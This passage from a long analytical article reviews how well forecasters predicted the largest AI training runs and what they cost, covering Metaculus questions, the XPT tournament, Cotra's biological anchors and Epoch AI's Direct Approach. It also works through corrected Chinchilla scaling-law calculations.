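The crowd's lower quartile was just above the Avogadro threshold of 6,970 petaflop/s-days, so it gave more than a 75% chance that a run of over one mole of operations would be public by then. This was in effect a third question about crossing that threshold, and the crowd was right this time.

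Two later dates resolved at 31,700 and 321,000 petaflop/s-days. Converting the results to FLOP shows which runs probably set them, and so roughly when each date fell:

- 13,500 petaflop/s-days is 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches Megatron-Turing with its repeated forward pass. The first date therefore fell after October 2021 and before Google published PaLM in 2022.
- 31,700 is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 10% more than PaLM. This fits Minerva, the model that Google made by training PaLM further, and a date before GPT-4 came out in March 2023.
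- 321,000 is 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, between the current estimates for GPT-4 (243,000 petaflop/s-days) and Gemini 1.0 Ultra (about 580,000). Metaculus may have used an older estimate for one of them.

One version of the question on Metaculus shows the first date's quartiles next to the result of 321,000, but the scores suggest that the two are mismatched. The result is almost nine times the upper quartile, yet the crowd's baseline score was +26.7. A positive score means that the crowd put more probability near the result than an even spread would have, which is hard to reconcile with so large a miss.

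Counting Megatron-Turing's operations in the usual way, without the repeated pass, would have put the result at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, still inside the middle half of the forecasts. A bigger problem is that forecasters may have been able to update after Microsoft and Nvidia announced the model. But the quartiles differ by a factor of almost five, so most forecasters probably didn't know the answer.

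### Prieto's review of the AI Progress Tournament

One good forecast is weak evidence of a crowd's skill. A larger sample comes from 111 questions that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Forecasters predicted outcomes from six months to more than six years ahead, with cash prizes for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

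To check for bias, Prieto took the site's combined forecast when each question closed and found the percentile at which the true value fell. These percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100 if forecasts are unbiased, and bunch at the low end if forecasters expect too much progress.

He found no evidence of bias across all the questions together, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both compute and the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic indicators, but by so little that it could have been chance.

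This is weak evidence that forecasters overestimate the size of the largest training runs. The compute category included the speeds of machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, and Prieto doubted that these had much to do with AI. Most of those machines run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics cards. The category's biggest misses were on the price of graphics cards, which rose sharply when supply problems after the pandemic coincided with demand from cryptocurrency miners.

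Prieto measured the forecasts' accuracy with a logarithmic score, on which an even spread over the allowed range scores zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions about amounts. If these are base-2 logarithms, a typical forecast in the tournament put about 1.6 times as much probability near the true value as an even spread would have, compared with 4.5 times for the wider set of questions. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts beat an even spread. Accuracy did not depend noticeably on how far ahead the forecast was made or on the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100.

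Forecasters gave too little probability to very low results, so when their forecasts were too high, they tended to be much too high. The true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than it fell between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated crowd, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

Prieto also scored an earlier series from late 2019 and early 2020, which Metaculus ran on a separate site for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Their average score on 11 questions about amounts was 1.77, with no sign of bias. The sample is small, though, and the questions may have been easier. Prieto cautioned that nobody else had thoroughly checked his analysis, and that most of the tournament's questions came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

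### The Our World in Data tournament

A better test of compute forecasts began on 12 October 2022, when Metaculus opened *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022). Forecasters predicted the size of the largest training run in Our World in Data's figures by 2023, 2025 and three later years, the last of them 2122. The forecasts came from participants in a public tournament and from a team of "Pro" forecasters from the top 2% of the site.

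Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* (2023) presented the forecasts on 1 February 2023, about six weeks before GPT-4 came out. Both groups were too low in both years:

| Year | Group | Median forecast (FLOP) | Largest known run (FLOP) | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pro | 6.5 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 7.7 |
| 2023 | Public | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 3.8 |
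| 2025 | Pro | 2.9 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 17 |
| 2025 | Public | 6.6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 7.6 |

The outcomes here are Epoch AI's current estimates. The tournament uses the earliest credible figure from Our World in Data, regardless of later revisions, so the official results may differ. The estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra could also be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to account for the whole miss for 2023. The miss for 2025 is much more certain, because Grok 3 has a high-precision estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and even a third of that is five times the Pro median.

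The Pro forecasters thought somebody would probably train a model larger than Minerva in 2023. They knew GPT-4 was coming, but not how much compute it had used. For the next few years they expected the largest runs to double about every 10 months, almost exactly the rate that Sevilla and colleagues had fitted to large-scale models earlier in 2022.

That growth rate was too low, but it caused the smaller part of the error. Between 2023 and 2025 the Pro median rose 4.5-fold while the record rose tenfold, which accounts for a factor of 2.2 out of 17. The rest of the error was already present at the end of 2023, by which time the Pros had expected the record to rise about 2.4-fold from Minerva, but it had risen 18-fold.

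The public tournament's forecast was closer than the Pros' in both years. This is weak evidence about who forecasts better, because both years' forecasts depended on much the same judgement about how much larger the next generation of training runs would be.

### Spending forecasts in the persuasion tournament

In 2022, forecasters who predicted the cost of the largest run made a similar mistake, but they recorded more of their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October of that year, with 80 superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 89 experts on topics related to existential risk. One question was how much the developer of the largest AI experiment would spend on compute by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

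For 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The superforecasters' 90% range was $10 million to $70 million.

Rose Hadshar and the institute compared these forecasts with one Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made in 2020 for her model of when transformative AI might become affordable. Cotra expected the most expensive run to cost $1 billion by 2025, which required spending to double about every six months.

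The scores of the two forecasts depend on how one prices a run. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $60 million, already well above the superforecasters' median for a year later. For the first year of Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, which was 2024 at the latest, 17 forecasters had a median of $128 million and a middle range of $60 million to $214 million, and the question resolved at $178 million. By that figure, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of five. Cotra was too high by a factor of 2.8 if Grok 4 cost about $360 million in amortized terms, or 1.4 at rental prices.

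The superforecasters' longer-range forecast was less accurate. Their medians imply that spending would double only every 8.4 years after 2024, reaching about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4 passed that amount in 2025, according to the amortized estimate.

The main disagreement in the tournament was over what to extrapolate. Some forecasters took the cost of recent projects and applied a modest multiplier. Others followed Cotra and asked how much a company would be willing to pay if AI were profitable enough. The case for low spending included several arguments:

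- The most expensive runs seemed stuck at around $10 million. GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million, when the old trend called for $200 million to $1.5 billion by 2021.
- AI Impacts had calculated that the trend would exhaust even the largest companies' budgets by about 2023 or 2024.
- Technology companies such as Meta and Google were cutting costs in 2022.
- DeepMind's Chinchilla had shown that large models needed more text than anyone had expected, so a shortage of text would keep models small. One team thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla.

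The first argument was the strongest because it was based on actual runs. The second was about when spending would have to stop growing, but $35 million was less than a five-hundredth of the ceiling AI Impacts had published for a private company. The Chinchilla argument treated a model's size as a measure of the compute needed to train it, but Chinchilla was much smaller than Gopher and used about as much compute. GPT-4's estimated compute is about 36 times Chinchilla's.

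On the other side, forecasters cited competition between wealthy companies, rivalry between the United States and China, and the fact that companies had barely begun to make money from AI. These arguments gave forecasters no trend to extrapolate, which may be why they changed the median forecast so little.

### Whether the errors run in one direction

The forecasts made in 2018 and 2019 were too high, the January 2021 forecast was slightly too high, and the 2022 forecasts were far too low. The record so far therefore doesn't support a simple correction such as multiplying every forecast by five.

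The most likely explanation is that forecasters extended the trend of the previous few years. Those writing in 2018 and 2019 had just seen OpenAI's chart and expected its pace to continue. By 2022, the record had barely moved for several years after AlphaGo Zero, and a tenfold jump in a year no longer seemed likely. Cotra wrote during the same lull but started from what companies could afford and might gain, and her forecast for 2025 was one of the closer ones.

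There are too few separate cases to be confident of this. The 2022 forecasts of compute and of spending all missed the same surge, so they count as little more than one error.

The record also omits the 90% forecast that the US government would find a 10^26 FLOP model, a question that Metaculus annulled. The forecast was probably right about the compute, but the question could have resolved No if it had stood, because nobody was left to make the finding after the reporting rules ended.

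### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

The question most like the Avogadro ones comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which asks whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Grok 4 had already used about half that much compute in July 2025. If the record had grown fivefold a year from there, it would have passed 10^27 FLOP that December. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run.

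This looks much like 2018, when the record was a quarter of a mole and the trend implied a crossing within months. But a hidden run is far more plausible now, because developers disclose so little. The rules give priority to a developer's own statement and otherwise rely on Epoch AI's estimate, whatever its confidence grade. If a model appears without a compute figure, the administrators wait for one. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both the chance of a qualifying run and the chance that a usable figure for it will be available. If these are 90% and 60%, the chance of a Yes is only 54%.

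The 2021 question on maximum compute by the end of the decade has not yet resolved, but Metaculus stopped taking forecasts on it in March 2025, four months before Grok 4's release. The only unresolved forecast that Metaculus shows has a median of 71.9 million petaflop/s-days and a lower quartile of 7.02 million. The lower quartile is about a fifth above the 5.8 million estimated for Grok 4, so forecasters gave a 75% chance that the record would exceed Grok 4's compute by at least that margin.

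The forecast appears to be for the end of 2030. It can be set against two projections from Grok 4:

| Basis for the end of 2030 | FLOP | Moles |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 25th percentile | 6.1 × 10^26 | 1,000 |
| Metaculus, median | 6.2 × 10^27 | 10,300 |
| Metaculus, 75th percentile | 9.5 × 10^28 | 158,000 |
| Grok 4 growing 2.25 times a year | 4.3 × 10^28 | 71,000 |
| Grok 4 growing 5 times a year | 3.4 × 10^30 | 5.6 million |

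The rate of 2.25 comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress. The supplement projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow at that rate for three years. A training run that used a constant share of the stock would grow equally fast. Extending that rate to 2030 goes beyond the supplement's forecast.

The Metaculus median implies that training compute will grow only 1.6 times a year from Grok 4. AI chips' performance per dollar improves at close to that rate, so the median also implies that spending on the largest run will almost stop growing. Some of the Pro forecasters in the Our World in Data tournament expected such a slowdown to begin between 2025 and 2040.

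Fivefold annual growth until 2030 also seems unlikely, because the largest run would need too much power. A one-gigawatt site full of B200 chips could perform about 3.9 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. The run of 3.4 × 10^30 operations that growth implies would need the equivalent of about 870 such sites, or about 140 if the energy needed per operation fell by 31% a year for five years. The middle projection would need 11 sites, or fewer than two with the same improvement. A record of a few times 10^28 operations therefore looks more plausible than the Metaculus median or the unbroken trend, provided that companies still see a reason to put so much of their compute into one run.

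Metaculus's question on the cost of the most expensive training run has medians of $379 million, $873 million and about $1 billion for later years. The question's scale ends at $1 billion, so the last median would be about the same whether forecasters expected a run to cost slightly more than that or ten times as much.

Other forecasters predict how many models will exceed a compute threshold, which depends less on one company's decision to attempt a giant run. Kumar and Manning expect 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a range of 45 to 148. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected 10 notable models above that threshold by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts are roughly consistent, but both rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. They will also be hard to score, because a shortfall could mean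 either that companies trained fewer large models or that they disclosed less about them. Among the leading models of 2025, only Grok 3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

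## Predicting human-level AI from compute milestones

To predict what AI will be able to do from a forecast of the largest training run, forecasters also need an estimate of how much compute a given ability requires. They usually choose an amount that would be enough for human-level AI and find the year in which the trend reaches it. Any error in the trend carries over to that year. The amount is even harder to estimate than the trend, because human-level AI did not exist when the forecasters wrote, and most of them used a number from biology.

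### Carey's three milestones

Ryan Carey's 2018 article for AI Impacts, which set the spending ceilings for OpenAI's trend, also asked what the trend would pass before it hit them. He considered three milestones for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the breadth of human ability:

- **A human childhood:** the compute needed to simulate a brain for 18 years.
- **AlphaGo Zero's games:** the compute needed to simulate a brain while it plays 2.5 million games of Go, about the number AlphaGo Zero needed to become superhuman. At an hour a game, that takes 285 years.
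- **The evolution of the brain:** the compute needed to simulate 10^25 neurons, a generous count of all those in the animal kingdom, for a billion years.

The first two depend on how many operations per second it takes to simulate a brain. The estimates Carey used run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The median, 10^18, corresponds roughly to a model of the electrical behaviour of 10^11 neurons, and the highest estimate also covers the brain's chemistry. At the median speed:

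10^18 FLOP/s × 18 years (5.7 × 10^8 seconds) ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 940 moles

In his estimate for evolution, Carey used a range of 1 to 10^10 operations per neuron per second. The range below for AlphaGo Zero's games comes from applying his brain estimates to 285 years.

| Milestone | Range (FLOP) | Range (moles) | At the median brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human childhood | 1.7 × 10^22 to 5.7 × 10^33 | 0.03 to 9 billion | 940 moles |
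| AlphaGo Zero's games | 2.7 × 10^23 to 9 × 10^34 | 0.45 to 150 billion | 15,000 moles |
| Evolution of the brain | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | 5 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^27 | – |

AlphaGo Zero had already passed the lowest estimate for the childhood milestone. If OpenAI's trend continued, the largest run would reach the median childhood milestone within three and a half years, by about the start of 2022, and the Go milestone 14 months later. The money would run out many decades before the largest run reached the evolution milestone.

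The trend did not last, but the largest training run, Grok 4, has almost reached the first of these medians. It used an estimated 830 moles of operations, 88% of the median estimate for simulating a childhood, and came about three and a half years behind Carey's schedule.

That is a poor test of the milestone, because Carey made it conditional on the AI having a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, similar built-in knowledge and similar data. If a run passes 940 moles without producing AGI, one of those conditions has failed, and the compute figure could still be right.

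Carey guessed that AGI would need less compute than the evolution milestone, since human designers supply most of the algorithm with almost no computation. He could not say whether it would need more or less than the Go milestone. General intelligence should take more examples to learn than Go does. But AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and the original AlphaGo, which studied them, needed about a tenth as many examples.

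He also suspected that simulating a brain takes far more operations than the thinking itself requires. Someone replying on an internet forum went further and argued for the lower estimates of the brain's computing power, including one of 10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate, the compute for a childhood falls to 9.4 moles, which GPT-4 passed in 2023, and the Go milestone falls to about 150 moles, which Grok 3 passed in 2025. Lower estimates for the brain also make today's training methods look less efficient by comparison.

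### Garfinkel's opposite reading

OpenAI had presented its chart as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that the same data could just as easily point the other way:

1. People already knew roughly how much AI had improved since 2012, and the chart did not change that.
2. It did show that compute had grown much faster than they had assumed.
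3. If compute was a main cause of the improvement, as OpenAI believed, then each increase in compute had bought less than they had assumed.
4. Growth that fast would soon run into physical and financial limits.
5. Progress should therefore slow down fairly soon, with AI less far along by then than people expected.

The size of the correction depends on what people believed beforehand. Someone who credited the progress to Moore's law would have assumed that compute grew 12-fold over the period of the chart, or 1.1 tenfold increases. It actually grew 300,000-fold, or 5.5 tenfold increases, so they would have overestimated the progress from each tenfold increase by a factor of five. If growth then slowed to the Moore's law rate of a tenfold increase every five years, another advance of the same size would take about 27 years.

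Garfinkel thought this should be the default reading because other fields treat fast-growing inputs as a warning sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research budgets have grown exponentially while progress has only been steady.

Garfinkel said a more optimistic argument would have to estimate the compute required to match the brain without reference to recent AI progress, show that this much compute would arrive before growth stopped, and show that having it would be nearly enough to train systems that do much of what people do. OpenAI's data might then move the projected date from ten years away to five. He doubted that anyone could make all three parts convincing, and Carey's conditions show why the last is difficult.

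One published reply treated capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If compute turns out to be higher than expected, either the algorithms are worse than people thought or capability is greater. Garfinkel's conclusion requires a fairly precise measurement of capability, which nobody had. The reply conceded that lowering the estimate of algorithm quality was probably right, but denied that this made human-level AI more distant. It counted about as many neurons in systems like AlphaZero as in a blackbird's cortex, so the most impressive gains might lie closer to the human level. A reader answered that a blackbird is vastly more impressive than AlphaZero, which if anything supports Garfinkel's conclusion.

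His third step also assumes that the systems on the chart produced the progress people had noticed. Some of the most important results, such as the transformer, needed very little compute, so not all of the field's progress depended on the 300,000-fold increase.

The predicted slowdown hasn't been properly tested, because compute growth never stopped for long. Growth fell below OpenAI's trend line, as both Carey and Garfinkel expected, but the compute used in the largest training run still rose about 3,300-fold from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, compared with less than 40-fold under Moore's law.

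The two readings are compatible in principle, because if every tenfold increase in compute brings a modest gain, enough of them will still reach any fixed level. Reaching human-level AI this way depends on how many tenfold increases separate it from current systems and whether anyone will pay for them. Carey's milestones range from below Grok 4's training compute to about 25 tenfold increases above it.

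### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, replaced the single milestone with a probability distribution over the compute needed for transformative AI (TAI). TAI means software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. That is a lower bar than matching people at everything, since software that only complements human workers could meet it. Epoch AI, in a visual guide to the report, describes the framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck to progress.

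Cotra used six hypotheses, or anchors, about the requirement:

- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, much like Carey's first milestone.
- The evolution anchor starts from the computation in the brains of all our ancestors and their relatives, like his third.
- The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
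- Three neural network anchors assume a model built like current ones but scaled up to the brain's level of computation. They differ in how long the model must wait to learn whether it did well.

Cotra put the most weight on the neural network anchors. Her central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, a speed at which it would perform one mole of operations in 19 years. She thought a transformative model would take more than that. She assumed it would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10^16 operations for each second of its experience, because AI designs in 2020 seemed cruder than nature's.

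The next step is to estimate the number of parameters. In typical networks each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations per forward pass. Cotra expected a model working at human speed to need between 0.1 and 10 passes per second, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and read, and how quickly they react. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Her distribution centres on 3 × 10^14, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. Training compute then follows from:

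training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations per second of experience. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience that make up one useful training example. KP^α is the number of examples, which grows with the parameter count P at a rate Cotra took from scaling experiments.

Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was H, the effective horizon, which is how long a model must work before it can find out whether it did well. For a model that answers customer service calls lasting several minutes, the effective horizon is probably much shorter than a call, because much of the work is learning to write sensible English, where each word is a separate test. Skills that evolution shaped over whole lifetimes, such as long-term planning, might need horizons of years. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

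The median requirement is about 10^31 FLOP (17 million moles) for short horizons and 10^38 FLOP (170 trillion moles) for long ones. Even the lower figure represents 10^15 seconds of experience, about 32 million years. Cotra gave only 5% of the weight to the lifetime anchor, which has a median of about 10^28 FLOP, and reserved 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

To turn requirements into dates, she forecast three more quantities: what a developer would spend on one run, how many operations a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would shrink the requirement. For the short-horizon anchor, she assumed that operations per dollar would double every two and a half years and that the requirement would halve every three years, until it had fallen about 100-fold. Starting from GPT-3's cloud price of $4.6 million for about half a mole, the cost of a 10^31 FLOP run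 falls quickly:

| Year | Fall in requirement | Gain in operations per dollar | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | $150 trillion |
| 2030 | 10-fold | 16-fold | $900 billion |
| 2040 | 100-fold | 256-fold | $6 billion |

If this anchor is right, a large company will first be able to afford the run during the 2030s. Repeating the calculation for the whole distribution of compute requirements gives the probability that enough compute is affordable in each year. *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the resulting probability of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

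Cotra distinguished between having affordable compute and having transformative AI. She thought the model would overestimate the chances of transformative AI in the first few years, since data and testing could cause delays, and underestimate them in the long run, when researchers might have found an entirely different approach.

The dates are sensitive to the inputs for money and hardware. When the Forecasting Research Institute kept her requirements but substituted some of its superforecasters' inputs, the median moved to about 2080, according to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

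### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, derives the compute requirement from how language models improve with scale rather than from comparisons with the brain. It assumes that a model could do a human expert's work if nobody could tell its scientific papers from the expert's, and it estimates how much training a model would need to reach that point.

Epoch AI started from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla:

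L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in 6ND. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest, L − E, measures how far the model's text differs from human writing. An ideal judge trying to tell the two apart gains about L − E of evidence from each token, so halving L − E doubles the length of text the judge needs.

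Epoch AI's central guess was that human judges need 53 times as much text as an ideal judge. It also guessed, with 80% confidence, that a transformative model would have to fool human judges for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens.

A worked example, with the middle of that range and a judge who wants odds of ten to one, shows how the pieces fit:

- 21,000 tokens ÷ 53 ≈ 400 tokens for an ideal judge
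- ln(10) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.0058, the largest permissible value of L − E
- With Epoch AI's central values (A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the cheapest model that achieves this has about 8 × 10^14 parameters and 1.8 × 10^18 training tokens.
- 6ND ≈ 9 × 10^33 FLOP, or about 15 billion moles

Epoch AI treated such results as a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to automate reasoning that need less compute than imitating human text so closely. It reduced each result's logarithmic distance from 10^25 FLOP, roughly the largest run at the time, to five-sevenths of its original length. This lowers the example to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor.

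The agreement offers limited reassurance because the estimate depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Under this scaling law, requiring the model to fool judges for ten times as long multiplies the compute by about 10^6.5, or 10^4.7 after the adjustment. The estimates of text length and of how slow human judges are both came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, and each range is wide enough to change the answer by many powers of ten. The scaling law was also derived from internet text, not scientific papers, and the example extends it to more than a million times as many tokens as Chinchilla was trained on.

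Epoch AI combined the compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. Projected spending started at $61 million in 2023, and its growth slowed as it approached a ceiling between 0.014% and 1.5% of world output. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 90% by 2084, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI presented these figures as what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not as its overall view.

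### Which of Cotra's inputs proved wrong

By early 2026, Scott Alexander thought Cotra's original median was about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that most of the framework had held up and that one input caused most of the error.

The review uses John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI's measurements with the forecasts in Cotra's report and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson at Open Philanthropy. The comparison uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better software. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software.

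Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, though they left out the lengthening of training runs. By these figures, physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, compared with the expected 2.8-fold or so. The larger error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year. The measured rate was 200%, meaning that efficiency tripled each year.

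Astral Codex Ten describes the task as crossing about twelve powers of ten. At constant growth rates, correcting one input at a time gives:

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to cross twelve powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| As expected in the forecasts | 3.6 times | 22 years |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7 times | 18 years |
| Efficiency corrected | 8.3 times | 13 years |
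| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 years |

Counting from 2020, the first row gives 2042, not 2052, because Cotra limited how far each input could go. The comparison between rows still supports the review's diagnosis, since correcting efficiency alone removes nine of the ten years of error. If the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI more recently estimated, physical compute would account for a somewhat larger share of the error.

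Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was a weak point, writing that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to about three years, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal that nobody can yet measure. Progress at the frontier turned out to be faster than in the study. But using the 16-month figure unchanged would have improved the forecast only slightly, cutting 22 years to 18.

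The review is less convincing on horizon lengths. It rules out Cotra's shortest horizon on the grounds that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and by February 2026 could do tasks lasting hours, without being AGI. But her horizon describes the length of the examples a model learns from, not the longest task it can complete, and a model trained on short examples may still learn to do long tasks. Also, no known training run has used the compute her short-horizon anchor requires, which is 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms. Even if efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would equal about 1.2 × 10^29 in 2020 terms, roughly an eightieth of that requirement.

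Several earlier critics look better in hindsight, though not always for the reasons they gave:

- The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model really depended on one or two rough guesses. He had Moore's law mainly in mind and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside, but that was the guess that mattered.
- Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra used single values for efficiency and hardware trends where she should have used distributions. This made the model overconfident. It gave about an 8% chance of affordable compute by 2030.
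- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method and expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten sees no such shift so far. But he had also argued that AI would come sooner than the 2050s either through a new paradigm or because the current one paid off early, and the second possibility now looks likely.

A newer objection concerns the comparison with the brain. Cotra had compared human technology with nature, for example dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph pointed out, in a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, that most of these comparisons would have come out much the same twenty years earlier or later. They are therefore weak evidence of how good AI algorithms were in 2020, which the estimate was supposed to capture.

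Not everyone agrees that a single wrong input is the right explanation. In the discussion of the review on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed a respectable-sounding date in advance, and that with a better figure for efficiency, some other input would have shifted to compensate. The reader noted that Cotra's 2022 revision made about five changes, all toward earlier dates, and that none simply raised the efficiency figure. Alexander replied that Cotra had only one suitable study, which left little room for adjustment. The reader admitted that the suspicion is very hard to disprove. Both explanations fit the published numbers, but only Alexander identified an error that anyone can check.

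The late date may have affected funding. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky wrote that he believed mistaken timelines, with Cotra's as the leading example, had guided Open Philanthropy's funding. He asked readers to check that belief before he built an argument on it.

### Where the dates stand

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. In a more recent post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% probability to near-full automation of AI research and development in 2026, and 5% to AI that outperforms the top human experts that year. These events differ from the one in her 2020 model, so the probabilities don't translate into a new median, but they put more probability on a single year than the model put on the whole decade to 2030.

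Davidson's 2023 model gave a median date of 2043, and Crox's update of it gives about 2030. Faster growth in compute and efficiency accounts for only part of that shift. On its own, it moves the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from a new and much less certain assumption that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.

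In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. Among the early forecasters, three AI 2027 authors moved their dates for a superhuman AI programmer later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier in the first quarter of 2026, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). The AI Futures Project reported that one of the two, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His milestone is an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming.

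Like Carey's and Cotra's models, the AI Futures Project's model estimates how much effective compute a milestone needs and when developers will have it. Carey and Cotra based the requirement on the brain, but this model bases it on the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research group METR.

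## What the same compute buys over time

Anyone who forecasts AI abilities from compute has to assume that a given number of operations corresponds to a given level of ability. This assumption works well for models that one developer builds in the same way at the same time, but badly across developers and years, because better methods and data produce more ability from the same number of operations. Published estimates of the yearly improvement in training efficiency range from less than 2 times to about 60 times.

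### What a scaling law predicts

The Direct Approach relied on a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to more than 400 training runs, but the constants they published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts, and fitted the formula again. The original constants imply that a model should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla had 20, and the paper's two other methods also pointed to about 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. With N parameters and D training tokens, the corrected formula is:

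L = 1.817 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

With 6ND fixed at exactly one mole, the lowest loss comes from a model with about 74 billion parameters and 1.36 trillion tokens, which is almost Chinchilla:

- 482 ÷ (7.4 × 10^10)^0.348 ≈ 0.080
- 2,085 ÷ (1.36 × 10^12)^0.366 ≈ 0.076
- L ≈ 1.817 + 0.080 + 0.076 = 1.973

A model with a loss of 1.973 gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 14%. A perfect predictor would average only 16%.

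If the model and its data grow in balance, the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power of compute:

L − 1.817 ≈ 0.156 × (moles)^−0.178

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute. The total loss falls only slightly, from 1.973 at one mole of operations to 1.921 at ten.

These values are extrapolated far beyond the runs used to fit the formula, whose largest model had about 16 billion parameters. *Skaling* (2026) compares the formula with a revised version on other sets of runs. In one test of distant extrapolation the two did about equally well, but in another the older formula's error was six times that of the revised version.

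The bigger difficulty is that the formula predicts loss, while forecasters want to know about abilities. Researchers understand fairly well how loss changes with scale, but *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) describes the research on particular abilities as much less clear.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

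DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla are the best test of the assumption near one mole of operations. They used nearly the same compute, even allowing for the dispute over Gopher's total, but divided it differently between parameters and training text. The table applies the corrected formula to both and to two other models of the period. MMLU is a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25% and human experts score about 90%.

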